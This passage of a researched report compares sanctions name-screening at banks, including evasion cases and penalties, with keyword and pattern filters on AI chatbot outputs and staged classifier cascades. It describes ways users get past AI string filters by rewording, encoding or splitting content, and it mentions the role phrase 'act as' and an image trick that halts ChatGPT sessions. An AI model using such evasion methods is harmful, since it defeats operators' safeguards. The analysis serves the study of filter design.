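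Testing a bank's filter can also be expensive, depending on what the bank does with a payment it catches. If the bank rejects the payment, the money comes back, and the sender can change the message and try again. In June 1995, Credit Suisse's Dubai office reported that American banks had rejected some of an Iranian bank's transfers because the Iranian bank's name was on them, and asked what could be done. HSBC's European arm made it easier for sanctioned banks to learn what the filter caught by returning flagged payments to them for "clarification", after which the sanctioned banks reformatted the payments. A party on the SDN List takes a greater risk, because the bank may freeze the whole sum the first time its filter catches an altered spelling.

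### Whether the cost of hiding deters anyone

Sanctioned people can read the list too, so they know which name to avoid. Screening therefore arguably stops mostly those who don't hide. The best direct evidence comes from Credit Suisse's 88 payments. American banks stopped every payment that included a listed name and none that left it out. The FCA's seven routes also support this argument. But both records include only attempts that investigators or firms later discovered, so they leave out listed people who never tried to use a bank because they expected it to detect them.

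Screening may achieve something even when people evade it, because evasion takes money, time and accomplices. There is good evidence of these burdens. Credit Suisse promised its Iranian clients that an employee would check every message by hand, the Sudanese banks needed willing satellite banks, and Aiotec needed a false buyer. There is much less evidence of how much business these burdens prevented. In two cases, closing one route mainly moved the payments to another. When Lloyds decided in 2003 to stop clearing dollars for its Iranian clients, they moved to Credit Suisse, whose Iranian dollar payments rose from about 49,000 in 2002 to nearly 200,000 in 2005. Then a Swiss rule that took effect in July 2004 required banks to name the sender in payment orders. Credit Suisse banned the phrase "Order of a Customer" and, as the U.S. Treasury Department also found, told its Iranian clients about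 other ways to route their dollars.

Legal risk seems to have had more effect. Lloyds' executives gave up the Iranian business after an internal report described the stripping to them. Credit Suisse decided in December 2005 to leave most sanctioned business, after a merger made it impossible to keep its American employees out of that work. The filters added to the legal risk even when they failed to stop a payment, because staff had to alter bank records to get past them. Altering records to conceal another crime is itself a crime in New York, and the staff left written instructions that prosecutors could quote.

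## What regulators tolerate

The staff who stripped names from payments did so knowingly, but most firms that deal with a listed party don't realize it, because their screen raised no alert or a reviewer dismissed one. Under American and British law, a forbidden payment is a breach even if the bank made it innocently. The authorities are much more lenient when they decide whether to fine the bank and how much. They almost never fine a bank for stopping innocent people.

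### Liability without fault

US sanctions law applies strict liability to civil penalties, so a firm can owe a penalty for a violation it neither intended nor knew about. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the violation was wilful. OFAC tells firms that anyone who processes an unauthorised transaction involving a listed party "has violated U.S. law". Britain adopted strict liability for civil penalties on 15 June 2022, according to Mondaq's *Irish subsidiary of Apple fined £390,000 by OFSI*. Before that, OFSI had to show that the firm knew or had reasonable cause to suspect that it was breaching sanctions.

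OFAC's regulations forbid dealing with sanctioned parties, but they don't explicitly require any particular kind of screening. If a bank's software misses someone on the sanctions list but the bank never handles their money, OFAC has nothing to penalise. Bank supervisors can also fine a firm for weak controls, as the FCA did with Starling.

OFAC's Enforcement Guidelines, which appear in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, soften strict liability considerably. OFAC can close a case without action, send a cautionary letter, issue a formal finding of violation without a fine, impose a civil penalty or refer the case to prosecutors. If it chooses a civil penalty, it starts from a base amount that depends on whether the case is "egregious", meaning particularly serious, and whether the firm reported the violation before the authorities found it. For one violation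 of the emergency-powers statute behind most sanctions programmes, the base amounts are:

| | Firm disclosed it voluntarily | Firm did not |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the transaction's value, up to $188,850 | A scheduled amount, up to $377,700 |
| Egregious | Half the legal maximum | The legal maximum |

The legal maximum penalty is $377,700 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. The schedule rounds values up in steps, so a $15,000 payment counts as $25,000. The base penalty for that payment would be $7,500 in the mildest category and $377,700 in the harshest, about fifty times as much for the same missed name.

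A firm must disclose early to get the discount. It doesn't qualify if another bank blocked the payment and had to report it, even if the firm knew nothing of that report. A bank may therefore pay at least twice as much if a better screen further along the chain catches its miss than if nobody else notices.

The quality of a firm's compliance programme has a less definite effect on the penalty. When OFAC decides whether a case is egregious, it gives most weight to wilfulness or recklessness and to what managers knew. A well-run programme makes a charge of recklessness harder to sustain, and may also lead OFAC to lower the base penalty. The guidelines specify no percentage for this reduction, but they generally offer up to 25% off for a first violation and between 25% and 40% off for substantial cooperation by a firm that did not disclose voluntarily.

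### Apple and SIS

OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019) describes how Apple's screening missed SIS, a Slovenian software company with which it had had an agreement since 2008. On 24 February 2015, OFAC put SIS and its director and majority owner, Savo Stjepanovic, on the SDN List as drug traffickers. Apple compared the new entries with its list of app developers that same day, as its procedures required, and found nothing. It later explained that its tool had failed to match "SIS DOO" in its own records with "SIS d.o.o." on the SDN List. The abbreviation "d.o.o." is the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd".

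By edit distance, those two strings are 40% similar if the software is case-sensitive and 70% similar if it ignores case. If it also deletes the full stops, they are identical. OFAC quotes the list entry as "SIS D.O.O.", so the full stops may have mattered more than the capitals.

Apple had other information that pointed to SIS. The address in its records matched the one on the list. It also had Stjepanovic's full name, but it recorded him as an "account administrator" and screened only people recorded as developers. In April 2015 Apple let SIS transfer some of its apps to the newly formed company mentioned earlier. In September SIS transferred the rest to a third company, whose owner took over the SIS account and entered his own bank details. Apple did not review these changes or do any further screening.

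An improved tool identified SIS in February 2017. Apple's finance team immediately suspended payments on the SIS account, but Apple kept paying the other firm that had received SIS apps. The apparent violations ended that May. (OFAC usually says "apparent" in settlements, which aren't final rulings that anyone broke the law.) Apple had made 47 payments for the blocked apps. According to OFAC, customers had paid Apple $1,152,868 for them over 54 months. OFAC doesn't explain why that period is about twice as long as the violations lasted.

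OFAC calculated the settlement as follows:

- The legal maximum was $74,331,860.
- Apple had disclosed the violations voluntarily and OFAC judged the case non-egregious, so the base was half of $1,152,868, or $576,434.
- After weighing the other factors, OFAC settled for $466,912, which is 19% below the base and 0.6% of the maximum.

OFAC counted "reckless disregard" against Apple, inferring it from the number and duration of the violations and the number of separate controls that had failed. It also held that the payments had greatly benefited SIS, since the App Store seems to have been SIS's main business, and that a company of Apple's size and experience should have done better. For three violations after February 2017, it also counted Apple's failure to act promptly on what it knew by then. In Apple's favour, the payments were small compared with its yearly business, it had received no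 OFAC penalty or finding of violation in the previous five years, and it had answered questions promptly.

Apple reconfigured its screening tool to handle variations in spelling and capitalization and each country's company suffixes, and began reviewing the tool's logic every year. It extended screening to the people and banks that receive developers' money. It also rewrote the instructions for reviewing possible matches, gave a senior compliance manager a larger role in escalated cases, and required sanctions training for all employees.

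Thad McBride, a trade lawyer writing in Report on Supply Chain Compliance (2020), thinks Apple would probably not have got nearly so large a reduction without both disclosing the violations and improving its controls. The penalty calculation supports his point about disclosure better than his point about controls, because disclosure determines the base amount, while improved controls ordinarily affect only the later adjustment, which was 19%. OFAC's decision that the case wasn't egregious mattered most. If OFAC had found it egregious, the base would have been half the maximum, or about $37.2 million. OFAC didn't explain why reckless disregard fell short of egregious.

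### Cobham, Amazon and a sports school

The American arm of Cobham, a defence and electronics group, had to pay because of a different matching fault. In 2014 and 2015 its subsidiary Metelics sold electronic switches through distributors to a Russian company called Almaz Antey Telecommunications. That company wasn't on the SDN List, but its 51% owner, JSC Almaz-Antey, was, so the 50 percent rule applied. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 27, 2018* (2018) reports that Cobham had set its screening software to "fuzzy", but the software returned only entries containing every word of the search. A search for "Almaz Antey Telecom" therefore missed the parent, whose entry didn't contain "Telecom". OFAC counted it against the companies that nobody had noticed the same two unusual words in both names.

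Amazon's failures were worse. According to OFAC (2020), between 2011 and 2018 its screening didn't flag orders for "Yalta, Krimea", although Yalta is a city in Crimea and "Krimea" is a common variant spelling. It also missed orders shipped to Iranian embassies. In several hundred instances it missed people on the sanctions list whose names and addresses were spelled correctly.

| Firm | Value of the dealings | Legal maximum | Base penalty | Paid |
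|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobham | $745,342 | $1,990,644 | $125,010 | $87,507 |
| Apple | $1,152,868 | $74,331,860 | $576,434 | $466,912 |
| Amazon | About $269,000 | $1,038,206,212 | $134,523 | $134,523 |

All three firms disclosed voluntarily, and OFAC judged none of the cases egregious. Cobham's base penalty was low because one shipment accounted for nearly all the money and the cap per violation was then $125,000. Two shipments of samples worth $10 each added only $10 to the base. Amazon paid exactly half the value of its dealings, though it had missed exact names hundreds of times and its legal maximum exceeded a billion dollars. Because the formula is based on the value of what got through, the penalty is a poor measure of how bad a screen was, and a retailer of cheap goods can run a very bad filter for years and pay only a modest penalty.

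A firm that discloses violations too late faces a larger penalty. IMG Academy, a sports school in Florida, did no sanctions screening and had 89 prohibited dealings with two listed people between 2019 and 2025, most of them connected with tuition. JD Supra's *OFAC Enforcement Update* reports that the school held full names that matched the list. The school contacted OFAC as soon as it discovered the problem, but Hughes Hubbard explains that OFAC had already opened an investigation and so gave no credit for disclosure. IMG settled in February 2026 for the full scheduled amount, $1.72 million.

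### A Russian name on a British passport

The Bank of Scotland case is closer to the spelling problems that Huyut measured. On 6 February 2023, a man on the UK list opened an account at Halifax, one of the bank's brands, with his British passport. According to OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), the passport differed from the list by one changed letter and one extra letter in his first name, a missing middle name, and one changed letter in his surname. The sanctions screen raised no alert, although the letter changes were common variants in English spellings of Russian names.

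The bank's screen for politically exposed persons, people whose public positions carry a corruption risk, did find him the next day. That screen used a commercial list that included the passport spelling, but the bank hadn't bought a commercial list for sanctions screening. The bank didn't begin reviewing the alert until 20 February. The reviewer found that the customer had been under sanctions but wrongly concluded that both the EU and the UK had removed him from their lists, when only the EU had. Another £75,000 entered the account before the bank restricted it on 24 February, prompted by an investigation of a related account.

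The bank had processed 24 payments worth £77,383. OFSI set the penalty at £320,000 and halved it to £160,000 for prompt disclosure. The bank therefore paid about twice the value of the payments, whereas Apple had paid about 40% of the value of its dealings. Under OFSI's new guidance, disclosure and cooperation together can reduce a penalty by at most 30%, according to its *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026).

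OFSI acknowledged that no rule explicitly requires a bank to buy a commercial list. It still counted the lack of one against the bank, because it expects firms with greater exposure to sanctions to add alternative spellings of names to the official list, whether bought or compiled in-house. The bank learned how much of this OFSI considered reasonable only after doing too little.

### No official score

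The main authorities don't publish an approved threshold for sanctions screening. OFAC (2014) declines to recommend one even for its own public search page, and using that page does not limit a firm's liability.

The most detailed American rule is Part 504, which New York State's financial regulator has applied since 2017 to the banks and money transmitters it licenses. A firm must have a filtering programme "reasonably designed" to stop transactions that OFAC prohibits. The rule allows any matching technology that suits the firm's risks and sets no minimum score or recall. It requires end-to-end testing before and after a system goes live, continuing checks on whether the matching logic and thresholds still fit those risks, and documentation of how the system works. Each year the board or a senior officer must certify that the firm complies.

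The European Union left sanctions controls largely to national authorities until November 2024, when the European Banking Authority issued what EBA (2024) describes as the first common EU standards. They took effect on 30 December 2025, according to Comsure's *EBA internal policies, procedures, and controls guidelines*. In the summary given by Freshfields' *The EBA's New Guidelines*, payment and crypto firms must choose an "adequate and reliable" screening system and define which data it will check. AML Analytics quotes a passage that also requires them to "calibrate the degree of fuzzy matching", and takes this to mean that a firm should be able to document why it chose a threshold and show that someone independent of the vendor and the operations team has reviewed the choice.

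According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary (2026), the FCA similarly asks for screening that is calibrated, regularly tested and proportionate to a firm's risk. A firm is therefore safer with a threshold of 82, a written reason for it, a recent test and a short queue of alerts than with a threshold of 75 that nobody can explain.

Regulators have good reasons not to set a numerical requirement. Products score names differently, so no single threshold would suit them all. A required recall would mean little without a standard test file, and vendors would then tune their products to pass that file. A published threshold would also help evaders work out how far to alter a name. But without a number, firms have to infer what is expected of them from penalties, and each penalty concerns a failure that was obvious afterwards.

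### Daily checks in place of payment checks

European lawmakers have gone furthest in limiting screening because of its false alerts. An instant transfer in euros must arrive within ten seconds, at any hour, so nobody has time to review a possible match. Banks that screened each instant payment had to reject many flagged payments that turned out to be legitimate. The EU wanted most euro transfers to become instant, and it named these rejections as one of four obstacles.

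The Instant Payments Regulation, adopted in March 2024, moved the check for EU asset freezes from individual instant payments to banks' customer lists. Banks that offer instant transfers must check whether any of their own customers are under these freezes at least once a day and whenever new freezes take effect, as the ECB's *Instant Payments Regulation* explains. They may no longer screen the payer and payee against those EU lists during an instant payment. Each bank has already screened its own customers, so a second check seemed to add mostly false alerts, as the Wolfsberg Group had argued about domestic payments. The change doesn't cover other sanctions, such as those on the American list.

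The evidence lawmakers gave in the regulation itself is thin. According to its recital 25, quoted in Hogan Lovells' *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted party screening*, "the large majority" of flagged transactions turn out not to involve a listed party. That describes the share of alerts that are false, but a customer waiting at a till is affected more by the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent payments that are flagged. The large majority of alerts could be false whether that rate is 0.5% or 0.005%. If staff had no time to clear any alerts, the first rate would mean rejecting one innocent payment in 200, and the second would mean rejecting one in 20,000.

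The argument about duplicate checks is stronger, though it assumes that each bank's customer screen works. If Halifax misses a Russian customer because of the spelling in their passport, another bank's payment screen might catch the name, perhaps because that bank has bought a better list. Under the EU's approach, banks don't run that second check for EU asset freezes on instant payments. The loss is small if both banks would have missed the same spellings and larger if their systems differ.

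Daily checks don't remove the work of reviewing alerts. The law firm HFW notes that the EU modelled its approach on established British practice, but that people still need time to rule out false matches and investigate who owns a company. Payment firms must file annual reports, which the European Banking Authority and the Commission will use to assess whether daily checks work, according to Oliver Wyman's *Managing Risk And Reward In Instant Payments Regulation*.

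### Whether anyone answers for false alerts

Public penalties for sanctions breaches are rare, although compliance staff often complain that regulators punish misses and ignore false alerts. OFAC concluded 11 settlements and issued three penalty notices in 2025, according to Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement*. A single case made up about 81% of the $265 million total. In Britain, OFSI has had the power to impose penalties since 2017, but the £390,000 penalty on Apple's Irish subsidiary in March 2026 was only its fifteenth, according to Steptoe's *OFSI makes first use of new settlement mechanism* (2026). These counts show that a miss is far from certain to end in a public fine, but not what share of breaches go unpunished, because nobody publishes the number of misses and OFAC can close cases privately.

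American sanctions law tolerates false alerts more readily than missed matches. A bank that pays a listed person is liable even if it acted in good faith, but the emergency-powers statute protects a bank that freezes the wrong person's money in good faith. To get the money released, the owner can apply to OFAC with a description of the property, an explanation of why the freeze was a mistake and, where relevant, identity documents. None of the factors in OFAC's Enforcement Guidelines concerns customers whom a firm wrongly stopped. TransUnion did have to pay for its false alerts, but in a consumer-law suit brought by people it had flagged.

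Regulators do try to limit false matches. OFAC wrote to TransUnion about them, and it marks weak aliases so that banks can leave them out of screening. Its *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* advises firms not to block a transaction on an inexact match without discussing it with OFAC first, unless they have other information that the match is real. Its *False Hit Lists Guidance* of 2015 calls it "common and legitimate" to keep a list of cleared customers and suppress repeat alerts about them. Firms should review these lists so that an old clearance can't hide a new listing. If OFAC listed a second Daniel Orlov, born in 1991, the Leeds schoolteacher's name would have to raise an alert again.

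The EU rule on instant payments is the strongest evidence against the complaint that regulators ignore false alerts, because it forbids a check that produced too many of them. The complaint is still right about fines. Regulators have mostly dealt with false alerts through guidance and rule changes, which don't penalize a bank that keeps flagging too many people in its ordinary customer screening.

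Suppose a bank is deciding whether to lower its screening threshold, which would catch one more listed customer but raise 5,000 more false alerts. At ten minutes each and $50 an hour, reviewing those alerts would cost about $42,000. If the fine for missing that customer would be the size of Apple's, lowering the threshold is worth the money when the chance of being fined exceeds about 9%. Legal costs and bad publicity would justify it at an even lower chance. The bank's calculation leaves out the delays to as many as 5,000 innocent customers unless those customers complain or leave.

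## Keyword and pattern filters on AI outputs

A lexical filter checks text, such as payment messages or a chatbot's replies, against a list of patterns, each of which matches one or more strings. The pattern "Bluefinch" matches a single string. A regular expression, which is a short formula for text of a certain form, can match every run of sixteen digits. The filter acts on a reply if any stretch of characters in it matches a pattern, though some versions require two or more matches.

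The filter ignores meaning, as the Bluefinch example showed, so it is much better suited to blocking a specific string, such as a password, than a meaning that can be expressed in many ways, such as bad medical advice. Changing one character makes a password useless, but bad medical advice is just as bad when reworded.

### Kinds of filter on sale

The large cloud companies offer word filters with the AI models they host. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes one such filter in *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*. It checks users' prompts and the model's replies for exact matches. Customers can turn on a profanity list that AWS keeps up to date, and add up to 10,000 entries of their own, each no more than three words long. AWS suggests adding competitors' names, for example.

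Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · AI Practitioner*, a study guide to the service, explains that the filter ignores capitalization but matches only whole words, so an entry for "competitor" misses "competitors". *Denied words*, a help page from a smaller chatbot vendor, similarly says that an entry for "crypto" catches "CRYPTO" and "crypto!" but not "cryptography". Whole-word matching keeps a rule against "hell" from also blocking "shell" and "Michelle".

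Most banks would consider exact matching too strict, but their fuzzy matching works better on names than on prose. "The offer is now open" and "The offer is not open" mean opposite things, but they differ by only one letter and are 95% similar by edit distance. "Applications have closed" is close in meaning to "The offer is not open" but shares no words with it.

Microsoft's filter is more flexible. According to *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI*, each entry can be an exact string or a regular expression of up to 1,000 characters. The operator can apply a list to prompts, replies or both, and Microsoft also supplies an English profanity list.

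Operators use patterns mainly for credentials and personal data. *Content filters in Guardrails*, from the data-software company Cloudera, describes a filter that lets them either block a message or mask the matching text with asterisks. Its sample list masks "api_key", a label that often appears beside the secret code a program uses to log in. It blocks "CONFIDENTIAL" only in capitals, to catch a stamp on a document but not the ordinary adjective. The list also blocks "act as", a phrase people use to try to talk a chatbot into a forbidden role, but this would also block a question about whether a neighbour can act as a witness to a will.

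Some kinds of personal data are easier to match with a pattern than others. Email addresses have a recognisable form, and so do a company's own account numbers, which AWS customers can match by writing a regular expression. Payment card numbers also have a check digit, which lets software discard nine out of ten random sixteen-digit numbers. But no pattern would find a description such as "the dentist who lives above the bakery", which may identify someone just as surely.

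Some services also check replies for copying. Microsoft's *Content filtering* lists optional models that flag matches to known text and code. In *May 2026* (2026), the automation software company UiPath announced an "IP protection" check that uses Microsoft's technology and runs only on the model's output. String matching can detect word-for-word copying because the copy shares long runs of characters with the original. But copyright can also cover a close paraphrase, which may have no long runs in common with the original.

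| Filter | What it searches for | What the operator wants to stop | String or meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked names | A person's name | False claims about that person | Meaning |
| Profanity list | Listed swear words | Swearing, or abuse in general | Swearing is a string, abuse a meaning |
| Credential patterns | Text in the form of a key or card number | Leaks of a secret | String |
| Personal-data patterns | Email addresses, account numbers | Exposure of a private person | Partly both |
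| Copying check | Matches to known text or code | Verbatim copying | String |
| Custom blocklist | A codename or a competitor's name | Any mention, or any discussion | A mention is a string, a discussion a meaning |

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, people discovered that OpenAI's ChatGPT would not say "David Mayer". It gave an error message and ended the chat. 404 Media found that the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) added Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza, and attributed the errors to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. This would explain why, as 404 Media reported, disguising the name in the request didn't help, since the reply would still have contained the name.

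The filter probably began with Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who had exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. A few months later, Ars Technica's staff noticed that ChatGPT stopped at his name.

The settlement with Hood is a good explanation for the block on his name, but for the other names a history of complaints is only a plausible guess. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley and cited a Washington Post article that never existed, but he had not sued and said OpenAI never contacted him. Mark Walters, who did sue OpenAI for defamation, was not blocked. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* accused Ars Technica of claiming to know more than it did, and Ars Technica's reporter replied in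 the comments that the filter dated from the Hood settlement.

OpenAI said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" David Mayer's name. Techdirt reported speculation that the block stemmed from the case of a historian who was confused on terrorist watch lists with a militant using that name. If so, a false match on a government list led to a false match in a chatbot, but nobody has confirmed this.

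OpenAI had lifted the block on Mayer by 3 December. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several other names still caused errors. Two weeks later, in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) complained that OpenAI had defamed him and then deleted him. He noted that Zittrain had never asked to be blocked. He also argued that companies have little reason to correct such mistakes when they face no liability for them. The same argument about liability applies to banks' false alerts.

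The filter resembled TransUnion's name-only matching but had fewer safeguards. TransUnion's customers could compare a birth date before turning someone away. ChatGPT ended the chat for anyone who mentioned any David Mayer, including a teacher who wanted help sorting a class list. People could also exploit the false positives against other users. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that a barely legible name in an image could stop a session without the user understanding why.

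Hood complained about the false claim that he had been to prison. Blocking his name also stopped every true statement that named him, and it would not have stopped a false statement that identified him only by his office. The block did not apply to software developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface, and they still got replies containing the names.

### China's keyword libraries

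Banking regulators avoid setting a required score for name screening, but China's rules for public AI services include specific numbers. TC260, the committee that drafts the country's cybersecurity standards, specifies in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) how large a provider's keyword list should be and how many mistakes its model may make. A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), followed and took effect on 1 November 2025.

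| | TC260 document, 2024 | National standard, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of keyword library | At least 10,000 (recommended) | At least 10,000 (reference appendix) |
| Updates | At least weekly (recommended) | At least weekly (reference appendix) |
| Unsafe outputs in tests | At most 10% | At most 10% |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | At least 95% | At least 95% (reference appendix) |
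| Refusals of questions it should answer | At most 5% | At most 5% (reference appendix) |

The 10,000-keyword figure is a recommendation. The 2024 document says the library "shall" be comprehensive but only "should" reach that size, and that missing a "should" doesn't affect the overall result of an assessment. The 2025 standard puts the figure in an appendix of methods "for reference". Both texts call for at least 200 keywords for each of eight political and public-order risks, such as separatism and pornography, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums total 2,500, so a provider with a 10,000-keyword library decides which risks most of its keywords cover.

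Providers use the library for more than blocking replies. Both texts list keywords among the tools for cleaning training data, checking what users type and sampling a model's answers. The 2025 standard adds a requirement that models running on a phone or other device review their output with "technologies such as keyword libraries" and update the lists when the device is online.

The 10% limit on unsafe outputs applies to the model's output before any filtering, because both texts define model-generated content as what comes directly out of the model, before any other processing. With the minimum of 1,000 test questions, a model can give up to 100 unsafe answers and still pass. Under the 2024 rules, at least 90% of answers must be safe in each of three checks, one by human judgement, one by keywords and one by a classifier. A keyword check alone would count an unsafe answer as safe if it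 contained none of the listed words.

These rules cap wrongful refusals, whereas no banking authority mentioned so far caps false alerts. The test uses at least 300 questions that the model should answer, drawn from a bank covering subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnicity and health, where a crude word list is likely to block too much. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the questions, or 15 out of 300. But providers build their own question banks and may assess themselves, so a bad filter could pass if the questions are easy. The American research centre CSET, which translated the standard, also says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

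The 2024 document also requires providers to act against repeated attempts, with measures such as suspending service to a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets the provider choose the number and announce it. Suspension, like freezing a payment, makes it riskier to probe a filter. But it works only if the provider recognises the attempts, and providers use keywords and classifiers for that too.

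### A list of 6,178 biology terms

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, measured how well a large word list finds documents on a subject. They wanted to train a language model that knew little about the biology relevant to weapons, so they removed documents on it from the training text. To build the word list, they used another model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the subject, choosing terms that rarely appear in general text. They used Llama again to confirm that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own, then dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms.

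| Test documents | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers and rewritten versions of them | 98.02% | 58.28% |
| The same documents plus web pages | 98.21% | 44.02% |

The list missed about one relevant document in fifty. It also flagged many harmless documents, because they often contain terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that it flagged about 54% of the harmless documents in the first test.

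The second row adds almost nothing to the evidence on recall. The extra 7,664 web pages came from a sample of pages that the list had already flagged, so the list could not miss any of them, and every innocent page among them counted as a false positive. The sample is better evidence of precision on ordinary web text. Llama judged about 75,000 flagged pages in all and found the relevant knowledge in 8,538, so if its judgements were right, the list's precision on web pages was about 11%. This is much lower than either precision figure in the table, mainly because relevant documents are far rarer on the web than in the test.

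False positives did little harm in this experiment. The list alone would remove 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage, but a model trained on text filtered this way at every stage averaged 55.5% on four general tests, compared with 56.1% for a model trained on all the text. Blocking one in twelve of a chatbot's replies would be a much bigger problem for its operator.

Nobody who wrote the documents was trying to get past the filter. Scientists use standard terms so that colleagues can find and understand their papers, whereas an evader would avoid those terms. When the researchers had a model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and news-style articles, the list still caught nearly all of the relevant ones, but changing the format didn't require avoiding the listed terms. The 98% therefore shows that a list can find a technical subject when writers use its normal vocabulary. Like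 the figures from Huyut's test, it doesn't estimate recall against a motivated evader.

### Who gets caught by a list of bad words

An older study, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), shows how unevenly a word list's false positives can be distributed. It examined C4, a huge collection of web pages that Google researchers had assembled for training language models. To remove offensive material, the researchers had deleted every page containing any word on a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" words. The list was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting such words as users typed.

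Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into groups by topic, and only 31% were in groups that were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. They also read samples of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found nothing offensive or sexual in 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

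The list also removed pages in some dialects far more often than others. A program trained on tweets assigned each page to its most likely variety of English. The filter had deleted 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The program could mislabel pages, since web pages differ from tweets, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is nearly sevenfold. A string rule treats a word the same way whether one speaker uses it as an insult or another uses it as a friendly greeting.

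The study's totals show another effect, which matters for chatbots. The filter removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but those pages held 21% of the text. On average they were more than three times as long as the pages that stayed. If each word has a chance q of being on the list, and words are independent, then a text of n words is blocked with probability:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each word has an independent one in 10,000 chance of triggering the filter, the filter blocks about 1% of 100-word texts and 39% of 5,000-word texts. In real text the matches aren't independent, but longer texts are still blocked more often. A list that rarely blocks short answers may therefore block a large share of long reports, even if the reports are no more harmful.

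### Why a list can't cover a meaning

Gaddafi's surname has 96 spellings under the simple rules described earlier, so a vendor could list them all. Ordinary sentences have far more variants. A sentence with ten places where the writer can choose among four suitable words has 4^10 versions, or just over a million. It also has no longest version, because a writer can always replace a word with its definition, replace the words in that definition, or add another clause. A writer can also express the same idea in any language.

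A finite list of words can't include every wording of an idea. A regular expression can match infinitely many strings, but they must share some form, and the wordings of an idea share no form that distinguishes them from harmless text. Broader patterns would catch more wordings but would also block more harmless replies.

Users can get past a string rule and still get the meaning by having the content reworded without the listed terms, re-encoded in a form they can decode, or split so that no single piece contains the forbidden pattern. They don't need much skill with words, because the chatbot can do the rewriting. An operator can add rules for each disguise it learns about, as banks add aliases, but the next disguise may have nothing in common with earlier ones.

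In training, too, a model can learn about a name that has been filtered out. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) removed a named company from the signal that one model used to teach another, and the second model still acquired the first one's preference for that company.

### What string rules do well

Lexical filters still have advantages, most obviously speed. O'Brien and colleagues ran their filter on ordinary processors, without the expensive chips that language models need. It cleared about 92% of the documents in the main training stage by simple lookups, leaving only the rest for a possible second check. The same kind of search adds almost no delay to a chatbot, so it is also practical on a phone.

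String rules are also predictable. An engineer who adds "Bluefinch" to a list knows exactly which replies the new entry will block, and can search last month's replies to see how many harmless ones it would have blocked. A trained output classifier is less predictable, because a small change in wording can move its score across the threshold.

When a rule blocks something, the operator can find out why. In an example on Microsoft's community site, the error message named the custom list responsible, "ChineseBlockList", and gave the separate verdicts of the service's other filters. An outsider can also audit a lexical filter by reading the list and testing each entry, but only if the operator shares the list. OpenAI did not publish its list of names, so users had to discover the entries by trial and error. Publishing a word list also helps evaders, as publishing a sanctions list does.

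In the same example, the blocked prompt contained a Cantonese term for self-harm, which Microsoft's built-in self-harm filter had rated safe. The operator's pattern covered three ways of writing the first character, much as a sanctions list includes aliases. An operator can add such a pattern the day the problem appears, whereas retraining a model takes longer and may change its behaviour elsewhere. China's weekly updates rely on this speed. Operators also need to remove entries, or the list will slowly collect phrases like "act as" that mostly block innocent text.

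String rules are easiest to justify for fixed strings such as passwords, access keys and card numbers, because the operator can specify what to block and a paraphrase is useless to a thief. A model that accidentally repeats a customer's card number will normally write it in digits, and a pattern will catch it. The rules are less effective against someone who is trying to extract the string, because an encoded password can pass the filter and be decoded afterwards.

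## Screening in stages: string matching followed by language models or classifiers

String rules are fast but can't assess meaning, which language models can do more slowly. A cascade combines the two approaches by using a fast test to settle the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones to a slower, more accurate test. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the method to Viola and Jones, who in 2001 used a fast test to rule out most candidates when searching images for objects. Banks have long worked in a similar way, with software that raises alerts and staff who review them. The newer idea is to put a language model between the software and the staff, or in place of the staff.

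### Both must flag, or either can block

In an ordinary bank screen, the software and the reviewer must both flag a customer, so overall recall is the product of their two rates:

R = r₁ × r₂

Here r₁ is the share of forbidden items that the first test flags, and r₂ is the share of those that the judge confirms. In the earlier example of a bank and its reviewers, r₁ = 0.90 and r₂ = 0.98, so the two stages together caught 0.88 of the forbidden items. Even a perfect judge would raise that only to 0.90, because the judge receives only the items that the first test flags. In Huyut's Turkish-name experiment, fuzzy matching and a language model together found 91% or 92% of the listed people.

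A designer can instead run both tests on everything and let either one block. If their misses are independent, overall recall becomes:

R = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂)

With the same values this is 0.998, but the false positives now add up instead of multiplying. Suppose that the cheap test wrongly flags 0.5% of innocent items and the judge 1%, again independently, and that a million innocent items arrive:

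| | Both must flag | Either can block |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88.2% | 99.8% |
| Innocent items stopped | 50 | 14,950 |
| Items the slow judge reads | About 5,000 | About a million |

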